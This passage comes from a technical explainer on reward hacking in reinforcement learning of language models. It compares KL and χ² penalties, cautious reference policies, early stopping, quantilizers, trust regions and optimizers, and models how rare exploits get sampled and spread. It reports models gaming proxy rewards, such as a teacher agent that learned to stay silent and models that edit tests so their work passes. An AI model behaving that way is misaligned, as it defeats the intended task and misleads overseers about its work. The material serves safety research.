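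where $g$ is the gain in proxy reward. With the numbers used above, it guarantees a gain of 0.92 standard deviations instead of 0.75. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards in all five of their environments. Neither bound covers states that the reference policy never visits, because a correlation measured under that policy contains no information about them.

### The same repair for training on comparisons

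Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, applied the χ² idea to training on a fixed set of comparisons. They asked whether overoptimization occurs because the data contain too little information or because existing methods use the data badly, and concluded that the methods cause a good part of it.

χPO changes one line of DPO. DPO's implicit reward uses $\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. χPO uses $z + \log z$ instead, which amounts to adding a χ² term to the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ can multiply an answer's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Under the combined penalty, it can multiply it by only about $1 + R/\beta$, up to a constant. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these factors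 are about 22,000 and 11.

One of their examples shows how much this can matter when the learned reward is wrong. A familiar answer has a probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two other answers are so rare that the data may well contain neither. One should have a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the reward model swaps them. If the rare answers each start at 1 in 2,000 and $\beta$ is 0.05, DPO's target policy gives the worthless answer about 96% of the time. With the same wrong reward, χPO's target policy gives it about 0.5% of the time and the familiar answer more than 99% of the time.

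The combined penalty has a similar effect on the example with three answers. At $\beta = 0.2$, where the KL penalty led to the exploit over 99.9% of the time, the best policy gives the correct answer 67% of the time and the exploit 0.002%. At $\beta = 0.01$, it gives the correct answer 99.96% of the time. The improvement depends on the reference policy producing the exploit much less often than the correct answer. If it produced both equally often, no penalty of this kind would help.

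Huang and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons, χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. The number needed depends on how well the data cover that one policy, whereas for DPO it depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The proof assumes that people's choices follow a standard formula based on a single underlying reward, and that the model can represent the best policy. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities nobody can observe, so developers can't use the theorem to set it.

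They also trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table shows how often the model won:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods perform about equally with a common choice of settings, shown in the first row. The χ² term made bad settings much less damaging but hardly improved the best result. χPO still overoptimized, with its win rate falling from 56.5% to 48.0% with longer training at the higher $\beta$.

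### A reference policy that only imitates

All these penalties rely on the reference policy being safe. That policy is usually a language model trained to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to an imitation of trusted people is a much weaker safeguard than staying close to the people themselves.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. Training an imitator makes the divergence of the trusted people from the imitator small, so the imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever they do. But it can still give some probability to things they would never do. Suppose people never take some action and the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. A trained policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from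 the people.

The main theorem shows that a reward-seeking agent can exploit this gap. The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. Both fit the data so far equally well, so the second has less weight only because its program contains an extra instruction, which is short if the event and the reward are simple to describe.

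The imitator must therefore assign some probability to reward-maximizing behaviour after the event. If the added instruction took 20 bits, that probability would be at least about one in a million, and the penalty for an agent that switched to this behaviour would be about 14 nats. The penalty would apply only once, however long the agent then continued.

More data about the trusted people barely helps. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

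The ideal imitator is impossible to build, so they looked for the same effect in a real model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral as both the reference policy and the student. The reward was a small classifier's rating of how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

They first tried an ordinary per-token penalty but couldn't find a strength that worked. The agent either found a strategy with such a high reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or learned nothing. They instead built a hard limit into the policy, which gave the agent a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

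With a budget of 20 nats of divergence from the reference policy, the teacher learned to say nothing. Each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence let many replies fit into one conversation. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget to move towards silence but succeeded only part of the time.

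A limit of 10 nats would let a policy always do something that the reference policy does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The agent had probably moved much further from human behaviour than from Mixtral.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the untrained base model to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons, the base model to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%, and the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but a teacher who says nothing is easy to judge.

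The experiment supports only part of the theory. As the theorem would suggest, the agent found a simple behaviour that the reference policy had not ruled out, but this behaviour did not follow an unprecedented event. The reward was also unusually crude.

### Total divergence and divergence per token

The silent teacher also shows why an average per token can mislead. A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages less than 0.08 nats per token, but the agent used most of the 20 nats on the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget.

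When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without changing the total divergence budget, the divergence per token fell, but the behaviour did not become more normal. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence.

The formula for the best policy also uses the total, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million, a policy that always chooses it has a total divergence of about 14 nats from the reference. That is 0.14 nats per token over 100 tokens and 0.0014 over 10,000. A limit on the per-token average would therefore become looser as answers became longer, and recent models often reason for thousands of tokens before answering.

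### A more cautious imitation

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic Bayesian imitator as the reference policy instead. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, whereas the pessimistic one assigns each action its lowest probability under any hypothesis that remains plausible. If a teacher's chance of staying silent is 1%, 0.1% and zero under three such hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator uses zero. Any policy at a finite divergence from this imitator then never stays silent.

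These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. The method can make it very likely that the plausible hypotheses include the true description of the trusted people. If they do, a policy within any given KL limit of the pessimistic imitator is also within that limit of the trusted people. Coste and colleagues applied similar caution to the reward by taking the lowest score from several reward models.

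The proposal has drawbacks. Someone must be available to help, although the theory shows that requests for help become rare over time. A policy that avoids whatever people might never do also gives up some of what a more capable system could achieve. The main drawback is that nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large model, so this part of the work has no experiments. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the imitator, but they hesitate to recommend one where a failure could be catastrophic.

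Replacing KL divergence with another distance is not enough by itself to prevent reward hacking. Under a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any event, provably only actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. KL divergence at least ensures that anything impossible under the reference policy stays impossible.

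### What developers do with the penalty

Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to use a KL penalty, and several drop it when training models to reason. *DAPO* (2025), an open reinforcement learning system for language models, omits it because models that learn long chains of reasoning move far from their starting point anyway. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, sets the penalty to zero for the same reason and adds that keeping a copy of the reference model in memory wastes computing power. *DAPO* also rewards answers by a rule rather than a learned reward model, partly to avoid reward hacking.

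*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects need different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work best. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that, for small models trained on mathematics, a penalty coefficient of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but led to much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts.

These recipes don't show that the penalty is unnecessary for preventing reward hacking. They were tested for accuracy on tasks where a rule can recognize a correct answer, and on those tasks moving away from the starting policy is mostly an improvement. If the rule had a loophole, an objective without the penalty would not favor a common correct answer over a rare exploit with the same reward.

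Other recipes keep the penalty, though not always to prevent hacking. *ReviewGuard* (2026), on a model that assists with peer review, sets the penalty's coefficient to 0.1 to prevent overoptimization. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for catalytic materials, uses the penalty to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs". It averages the divergence over the length of the answer, a practice that Cohen and colleagues' results call into question. Neither paper's description of the penalty includes a comparison that isolates its effect on hacking.

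*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the penalty for a different purpose, to keep updates reliable. When the paper compares its own method with GRPO in experiments that start from an untrained model, it penalizes GRPO for moving away from the policy that produced the latest samples. Without that term, GRPO's error rose during training when rewards were sparse. The penalty can't hold the policy near its original behaviour, because the reference moves with the policy.

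Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the latest policy during training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek did this because the policy can diverge far from its starting point over thousands of steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does the same during prolonged training and uses the penalty mainly to keep the policy's outputs varied and the training stable.

Moving the reference weakens the protection more than it may seem to. If training reaches the best policy for strength $\beta$, adopts that policy as the new reference and repeats, each round applies the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $k$ rounds, the result is the best policy for a single penalty of strength $\beta/k$ toward the original reference. In the example with three answers, one round at $\beta = 1$ gives the exploit a probability of 0.01%, but five rounds give the same policy as $\beta = 0.2$, which chooses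 the exploit over 99.9% of the time. Real runs rarely reach the best policy before each reset, so they would drift more slowly.

Image generators provide more direct evidence about hacking. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that a KL penalty slowed training, as *Explicit Critic Guidance* also found, but that a stronger penalty usually produced better-looking images. Reward hacking was usually severe in runs with large and unstable divergence from the reference policy. When the reward came from a program that reads text in images, one fast-moving setting ended up producing plain text on flat backgrounds.

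*GARDO* (2025) tries to avoid slowing training by applying a fairly strong KL penalty only to images whose reward is uncertain. It also updates the reference policy as training proceeds. It learned as fast as training without a penalty, and its images did better on quality measures that were not part of the reward. The uncertainty estimate probably matters a great deal, because it directs the penalty towards samples where the proxy is more likely to be wrong, whereas a uniform KL penalty depends only on how rare an output was under the reference policy.

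## Stopping early and limiting the size of each step

Besides penalizing distance from a reference policy, developers can stop training early or keep each update small. Of the two, only stopping early caps the total amount of optimization.

### Where the path turns

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point, and together the policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that never choose at random. As in Skalse and colleagues' analysis, each reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree.

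Steepest ascent first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, this raises the true reward too. But a frequency can't fall below zero, so the path eventually hits a face of the polytope. It then turns and follows the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward starts to fall.

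For a single question with three answers, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose answer A has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0, B has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 3, and C has a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 2. The starting policy gives each answer a third of the time.

| Point on the path | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
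| Path reaches an edge | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 | 2 |

Training first moves probability away from A, which raises both rewards. Once A is gone, further training can raise the proxy only by replacing B with C.

The stopping rule requires an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the two rewards. If the path is moving at an angle $\varphi$ from the proxy's direction, the worst true reward that fits the bound lies at an angle $\varphi + \theta$ from the path. That reward rises only if $\varphi + \theta$ is below 90°, which is the same as $\cos\varphi > \sin\theta$. Training should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. In the example $\theta$ is 38°, so the threshold is 62%. Along the edge the proxy rises at 33% of its initial rate, which is below the threshold,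 so the rule stops training when the path reaches the edge, with a true reward of 2.4.

Karwowski and colleagues proved that this is the best point on the path to stop if the true reward is the worst one the bound allows. The proof uses the fact that the gain per unit of distance only decreases under steepest ascent. With an optimizer that lacks this property, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents the true reward from falling.

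The rule can lose reward by stopping training too soon. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, the same bound of 38° would have stopped training at the same edge, with the reward at 2.6 instead of 3. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids and randomly generated decision problems, with randomly drawn pairs of rewards. Without the rule, the true reward fell at some stage in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

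Setting the bound on the angle also requires some knowledge of the true reward. Developers might estimate the bound from expert judgements or from the data behind a learned reward, but if their estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as not stopping at all. The rule also requires the frequencies, which are hard to estimate in large environments such as text generation, where every partial text is a separate state.

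### Choosing at random from the best few per cent

A quantilizer limits optimization without needing a bound on any angle. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. The quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

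No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so expected harm grows by at most the same factor. With $q = 0.01$, an accident that trusted people cause once in a million actions happens at most once in 10,000 actions.

This bound is much tighter for rare disasters than a KL limit of the same size. The 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats, from the trusted distribution. A KL limit of that size would also permit a policy that causes the accident 38% of the time, because KL divergence restricts only the average log probability ratio, while a quantilizer restricts every ratio. In the earlier example with a correct answer, a wrong answer and a one-in-a-million exploit, the 0.01-quantilizer gives the correct answer 99.99% of the time and the exploit 0.01%, whereas no strength of KL penalty brought the correct answer much above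 70%.

Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee. It multiplies the probability of an answer of rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, which is never more than $n$, so best-of-100 also makes an answer at most 100 times as likely.

The post *when to use quantilization* explains when the bound is the best available. If an action's unmeasured effects can only be harmful, no other strategy earns more proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same cap on every probability ratio. If those effects can also be enormously good, a quantilizer may discard the actions that produce them, and only imitating the trusted distribution keeps a guarantee. If the possible harm has a limit, maximizing the proxy may do better.

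MIRI points out that much depends on the choice of trusted distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that each decision can make an action up to $1/q$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and these factors multiply. With $q = 0.1$, ten decisions in a row can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely. A quantilizer that chose each token of an answer separately would therefore give almost no protection for the answer as a whole.

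### Finding the peak for best-of-n

With best-of-n, stopping early means choosing a smaller n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proved that the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so it may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling.

The paper's method, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point. It replaces each answer's proxy reward with its rank $u$ and scores a sample of answers on the true reward. If $t(u)$ is the true reward at rank $u$, the average under best-of-n is $\int_0^1 t(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

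$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

For example, if $t(u) = u - u^{20}$, the true reward rises with rank until about the top 15% of answers, then falls to zero at the very top. Its average is 0.45 with one draw, 0.63 with four or five, and 0.16 with 100.

In one experiment, researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for its highest-scoring answers. They compared ordinary best-of-n with a tuned, softer version that picks at random among the n answers but favours higher scores. Even when the proxy was misleading for only the top 5% of answers, the tuned version achieved about 10% more true reward once n reached about 50. With some trained reward models, the proxy was misleading throughout, and the best setting was not to select by score at all.

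HedgeTune needs true-reward scores only once, for calibration. These could come from a better judge that is too expensive to use on every answer.

### When the exploit comes first

Stopping early works only if training improves the policy before it finds the exploit. On a hard task, the exploit may be easier to find than a correct answer. Suppose the starting policy gives the correct answer 0.1% of the time and the exploit 1%, with proxy rewards of 1 and 5 as before. As a KL penalty weakens, the share of correct answers peaks at only 0.15%, when the exploit accounts for 20% of answers, so even the best stopping point would barely raise accuracy.

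The share of correct answers stops rising once the average proxy reward reaches the reward for a correct answer, because from then on correct answers score below average. If exploits are common enough at the start, the average is already that high before the first update.

The useful period varies greatly in length. In Beigi and colleagues' run, hacking at first developed slowly enough to leave time for honest progress, but it returned much sooner when they restored the flawed tests. Some models have learned a loophole in about 50 steps.

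### Trust regions and clipping

Unlike early stopping, a trust region is meant to keep each update small enough that its predicted effect on the reward is reliable. A policy-gradient update makes this prediction using samples from the current policy, and the prediction holds only for nearby policies.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that the actual gain in reward is at least the predicted gain minus $C$ times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. Here

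$$C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest advantage and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is about 39,600 times $\epsilon$, so following the theorem strictly would allow only minute steps. The practical algorithm instead limits the average KL divergence to 0.01 nats per update. It taught simulated robots to hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty did not produce gaits that moved forward.

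This theorem applies to whatever reward is used in training. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the trust region helps the proxy reward rise steadily, but the theorem implies nothing about the true reward. A trust region can make hacking more reliable, because it prevents the failed updates that would have interrupted it.

PPO replaces the KL limit with clipping. For each sampled action, it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the action's new probability to its old one and maximizes the average of

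$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is now the clipping range, often 0.2. If a token with a probability of 10% has a positive advantage, raising its probability above 12% brings no further gain. If its advantage is negative, lowering it below 8% brings none. The minimum ensures that clipping never hides a change that makes the result worse.

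In Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task. The best KL penalty scored 0.74, and training with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39, worse than a random policy. These scores measure the reward used in training, so they show that limiting the size of each step improves training but don't show whether it reduces reward hacking.

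*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that clipping doesn't strictly enforce a trust region. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability past a boundary, but updates for other tokens change the same parameters and can still push that probability past it.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the probability ratio for one sampled token is a poor guide to how much the whole distribution has changed. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.01% to 1% gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, though it moves only about 1% of the total probability. Lowering a common token's probability from 99% to 80% moves 19% of the total but is not clipped, because the ratio is 0.81.

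Clipping restricts rare tokens tightly, and this flaw may slow some exploits. If clipping held exactly, a token's probability could grow by at most a fifth per update, so a token that started at 0.01% would need 47 updates to reach 50%. But an exploit that depends on ten unlikely tokens could become about six times as likely in one update, because the increases multiply. Qi and colleagues propose limiting the estimated change in the whole distribution instead, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens change more in each update. They report faster and more stable learning on mathematics, and note that rare tokens matter for exploration. Their method could also help a rare exploit spread, though their results don't test this.

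### What counts as a small step

Every optimizer also has a built-in measure of step size. Steepest ascent chooses the update that gains the most reward for its size, so the update depends on how size is measured. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, show that Adam with its moving averages switched off is steepest descent under one such measure. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) also describes Muon, a newer optimizer, as steepest descent under a particular measure of size. Schulman and colleagues derive the natural gradient by measuring steps with an approximation to KL divergence.

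| Optimizer | Measure of a step's size | Resulting step |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | Ordinary Euclidean length | In proportion to the gradient |
| Adam, without moving averages | Largest change in any one parameter | Equal change in every parameter |
| Muon, without momentum | Spectral norm: the most that the change to a weight matrix can stretch an input | Equal change in every direction the matrix's gradient contains |
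| Natural gradient | KL divergence between the old and new policies | Largest predicted gain for a given change in behaviour |

If one parameter has a gradient of 3 and another has a gradient of 0.1, SGD moves the first 30 times as far as the second, whereas a simplified version of Adam moves both the same distance. Muon does something similar with directions in a weight matrix, so it also amplifies weak signals relative to strong ones.

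The choice can determine whether training finds the exploit before the correct answer. In the earlier example, the exploit starts with a probability of one in a million and the correct answer starts at 20%. Here, each answer has its own logit, the number that the model converts into a probability, and training takes very small steps with exact gradients. Time is the number of steps multiplied by their size, and its units differ between rows.

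| Measure of a step's size | Highest probability of the correct answer | Time of that peak | Time when the exploit overtakes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, on the probabilities | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence (natural gradient) | 70% | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Largest change in any logit (simplified Adam) | Over 99.99% | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Euclidean, on the logits (SGD) | Over 99.99% | About 1 billion | About 1.7 billion |

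Every row has the same objective and ends at the same policy. With SGD, the update to each logit is proportional to the answer's probability, so the rare exploit's logit barely changes while the correct answer becomes dominant. The natural gradient cancels that factor. Its policy at time $t$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$, which is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $1/t$. This is one explanation for Gao and colleagues' finding that the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. Simplified Adam keeps only the sign of each update, which also removes most of the protection that comes from the exploit being rare.

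In real training, though, answers share parameters, so making one more likely affects the others, and gradients come from samples that may never include the exploit. Adam's moving averages also make its steps less uniform than in the simplified version. The example shows that how step size is measured can matter, but it doesn't show which optimizer is safest for a language model.

### Small steps add up

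For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. If distance is defined as the square root of the divergence, an update of 0.0001 nats covers a distance of 0.01. If 100 such updates point the same way, they cover a distance of 1 and reach about 1 nat. If their directions are independent, the squared distances add instead, for a total of about 0.01 nats.

A proxy that consistently rewards an exploit keeps pushing the policy in the same direction, so even small updates tend to add up. Gao and colleagues saw this pattern with PPO, even though PPO limits each update.

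A single update can also change the policy more than its limit suggests. The trust region of Schulman and colleagues measures the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one, the reverse of the order in the usual KL penalty. An update can therefore raise an action's probability from one in a million to nearly 1% and stay within the limit of 0.01 nats. The same change would be about 0.08 nats in the penalty's order.

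### Do bounded updates make surprising exploits unlikely?

A more hopeful argument, from online discussions of AI safety, is that bounded updates could make reward hacking less likely. Older policy-gradient methods limited changes to the parameters or set no limit, while newer ones increasingly limit changes in the probabilities of actions. An agent trained with the newer methods moves gradually towards actions that have already scored well. It should therefore be unlikely to jump to a bizarre, high-scoring plan unless something similar has already worked. If so, the newer limits, which researchers adopt to make training more stable, also make it safer.

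The argument is reasonable for a sudden jump to an unfamiliar plan. But an exploit that surprises the designers may not be improbable for the model, and the model can reach it through a series of small steps that are each rewarded.

A common reply is that KL limits mostly keep the text natural, so a model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead to a hack. Suppose a 1,000-token program solves the task honestly or cheats depending on one token, and the reference policy picks the cheating token 1% of the time. Always picking it adds only 4.6 nats to the KL divergence, and every line still looks like ordinary code. A small change in the probabilities of actions can completely change the outcome, which is what the designers care about.

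Wahi reaches a similar conclusion about distance in general. The distance a policy has moved puts an upper bound on how much errors in a score can matter, but we can't use it to rank methods by how vulnerable they are, because a small move towards a scoring error can do more damage than a large move away from it.

### Comparing optimizers in practice

Two comparisons from 2026 show that the choice of optimizer affects reinforcement learning on language models, but neither was designed to measure reward hacking. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and code. SGD matched or beat AdamW in most comparisons. With the largest Qwen model and longer answers, SGD averaged 70.0% across six benchmarks, against 69.5% for AdamW, and changed fewer than 0.02% of the parameters. This shows that a small change in parameters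 can produce a large change in behaviour, so changing fewer parameters does not necessarily leave less room for an exploit.

*When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon and AdamW on household tasks in a text-based simulator. With one training method, a high learning rate for Muon raised a small model's success late in training from 29% to 55%. But Muon's updates were about 3.5 times as large as AdamW's, and the gain disappeared when the researchers matched update sizes. Step size seems to explain much of the advantage, rather than Muon's geometry.

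Ruan and colleagues also ran the small model in a simulated online shop, where Muon raised the score for partly completed tasks late in training from 0.20 to 0.85, while full completion remained rare. An agent can earn partial credit legitimately, so this gap between partial credit and full completion isn't evidence of hacking, but a study of hacking would examine gaps like it. A direct test would train models with different optimizers on the same flawed reward, match them on proxy reward, and compare their true reward.

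## Training can only reinforce behaviour that it samples

A policy-gradient update makes an output more likely only after the model has produced it and it has scored above average. An exploit that never appears during training has no effect on the updates, however high it would have scored. This limit applies even without a penalty, reference policy or stopping rule. How well it protects against an exploit depends on how rare the exploit is at the start and whether it stays rare.

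### How long an exploit takes to appear

In the example with three answers, the exploit starts with a probability of one in a million. At 512 samples per step, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the exploit should first appear after about 1,950 steps on average. The table shows how that wait changes with the starting probability. The last column uses the length of R1-Zero's training.

| Starting probability | Average steps until the first sample | Chance of a sample within 1,000 steps | Chance within 10,400 steps |
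|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1,950 | 40% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.95 million | 0.05% | 0.5% |

These figures assume that the exploit's probability stays the same until it first appears, but learning the task can lower it. Suppose each answer has its own logit and the baseline is the group's average score. The advantages in a group then sum to zero, so an update raises the correct answer's logit, lowers the wrong answer's by the same amount, and doesn't change the logits of unsampled answers. By the time the model answers correctly 99% of the time, the exploit's probability has fallen to about one in 4 million, and the average wait for it has grown to about 7,900 steps.

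Once the exploit appears, it spreads slowly at first and then very fast. Suppose, for simplicity, that each sampled exploit doubles the odds of the exploit and that nothing else changes them. Going from one in a million to even odds then takes 20 doublings and about 3,900 steps. Half of that time passes before the exploit first appears, while the last ten doublings take only about four steps. A developer watching the average reward would see almost no change for thousands of steps and then a sudden jump.

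The size of the exploit's reward may matter little at this stage. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so an exploit that outscores 15 equally rewarded answers has an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, whether it scores 5 or 500. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, a high enough score can outweigh the exploit's rarity, however rare it is.

### How many successes a run needs

Sampling a behaviour once may not be enough for training to reinforce it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles, so they could control how often a model would try each action. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest four times in five. In a few puzzles the key never works, and the player has to switch to another tool, such as a hammer. After two failures, switching is more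 likely to work than trying the key again.

The researchers varied how often the puzzles showed this switch, then trained the models with GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts each. When the switch appeared in 1 in 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in at most 1 in 232, none of 90 runs did. Training reduced the switch's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

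A group of attempts teaches the switch only if at least one attempt makes it and wins. If one attempt does so with probability $p$, a group of $N$ attempts contains a winner with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 10% with 10 expected successes, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. The learning rate, optimizer and model size changed how many expected successes were needed, but their number still predicted whether a run learned the switch.

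If the threshold of 35 applied to a language model trained on 32 groups of 16 answers per step, an exploit that appeared in one in 1,000 answers at the start would need about 70 steps for even odds, and one that appeared in one in a million would need about 68,000. The largest model in these experiments had only 85 million parameters, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale.

More training can reinforce even a rare behaviour. With four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, almost exactly as expected from the count. Larger groups made learning the switch less likely. With the same total number of attempts, only 1 of 10 runs learned it in groups of 256, compared with 9 of 10 in groups of 4. Larger groups might slow the spread of a rare exploit in the same way, but they would also slow the spread of a rare honest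 solution.

The results also show that a model can learn a behaviour in situations where it never tried it during training. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned the switch for none of the nine tested rules. It learned the switch for all nine in 53 runs and for only some of them in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Training had reinforced a general tendency to try the alternative tool. A model that earns reward by editing tests in one environment might also start editing them in another where it never had before.

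### Exploits that a model can work out

A probability of one in a million is reasonable for an exploit that a model finds by accident, but a capable model can also find one by reasoning. That reasoning is not so rare, though the exact code may be extremely unlikely as a string of tokens. Suppose a model considers how the program will check its answer in 5% of attempts, and finds a flaw in a tenth of those. It then produces an exploit in 0.5% of attempts, or two or three times per step on average, and has a 92% chance of producing at least one in the first step.

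Partial rewards can also help training find an exploit sooner. Suppose an exploit requires three independent choices that each have a probability of 1%. The complete exploit appears about once in a million samples, so training will rarely reinforce it if nothing else is rewarded. But each choice appears about five times per step, so training can reinforce the choices separately if each one adds a little reward.

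### The effect of starting conditions

Even when a model produces both honest solutions and exploits from the beginning, their starting frequencies affect which one it learns first. The research group Geodesic analysed this with a simple model in which each kind of answer has its own logit. Under exact gradients, the logit of answer $i$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

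where $\pi_i$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward.

In one of Geodesic's examples, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average because it succeeds 80% of the time, a hack always earns 1, and a failed attempt earns 0. Suppose the model starts with 10% honest attempts, 1% hacks and 89% failures. The average reward is then 0.09, and the logit for honest attempts rises about eight times as fast as the logit for hacks. But once honest attempts dominate, the average reward is close to 0.8, so honest attempts have almost no advantage while hacks still have one. With exact gradients and enough training, the policy in this example always ends up hacking.

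Real training uses a limited number of samples, so chance affects the result. Geodesic simulated many runs from the same starting point and found that some learned the hack even where exact gradients would have led to the honest solution in the same number of steps. If the first few batches happen to contain more hacks than usual, hacks become more common in later batches too.

If honest attempts and hacks earn the same reward, training widens the lead of whichever was more common at the start. A pass-or-fail check therefore protects well against hacking once a model can solve nearly every task honestly, as long as hacks are rare at that point. Greater ability can make hacking either less or more likely, depending on whether the model first gets better at the task or at finding flaws in the check.

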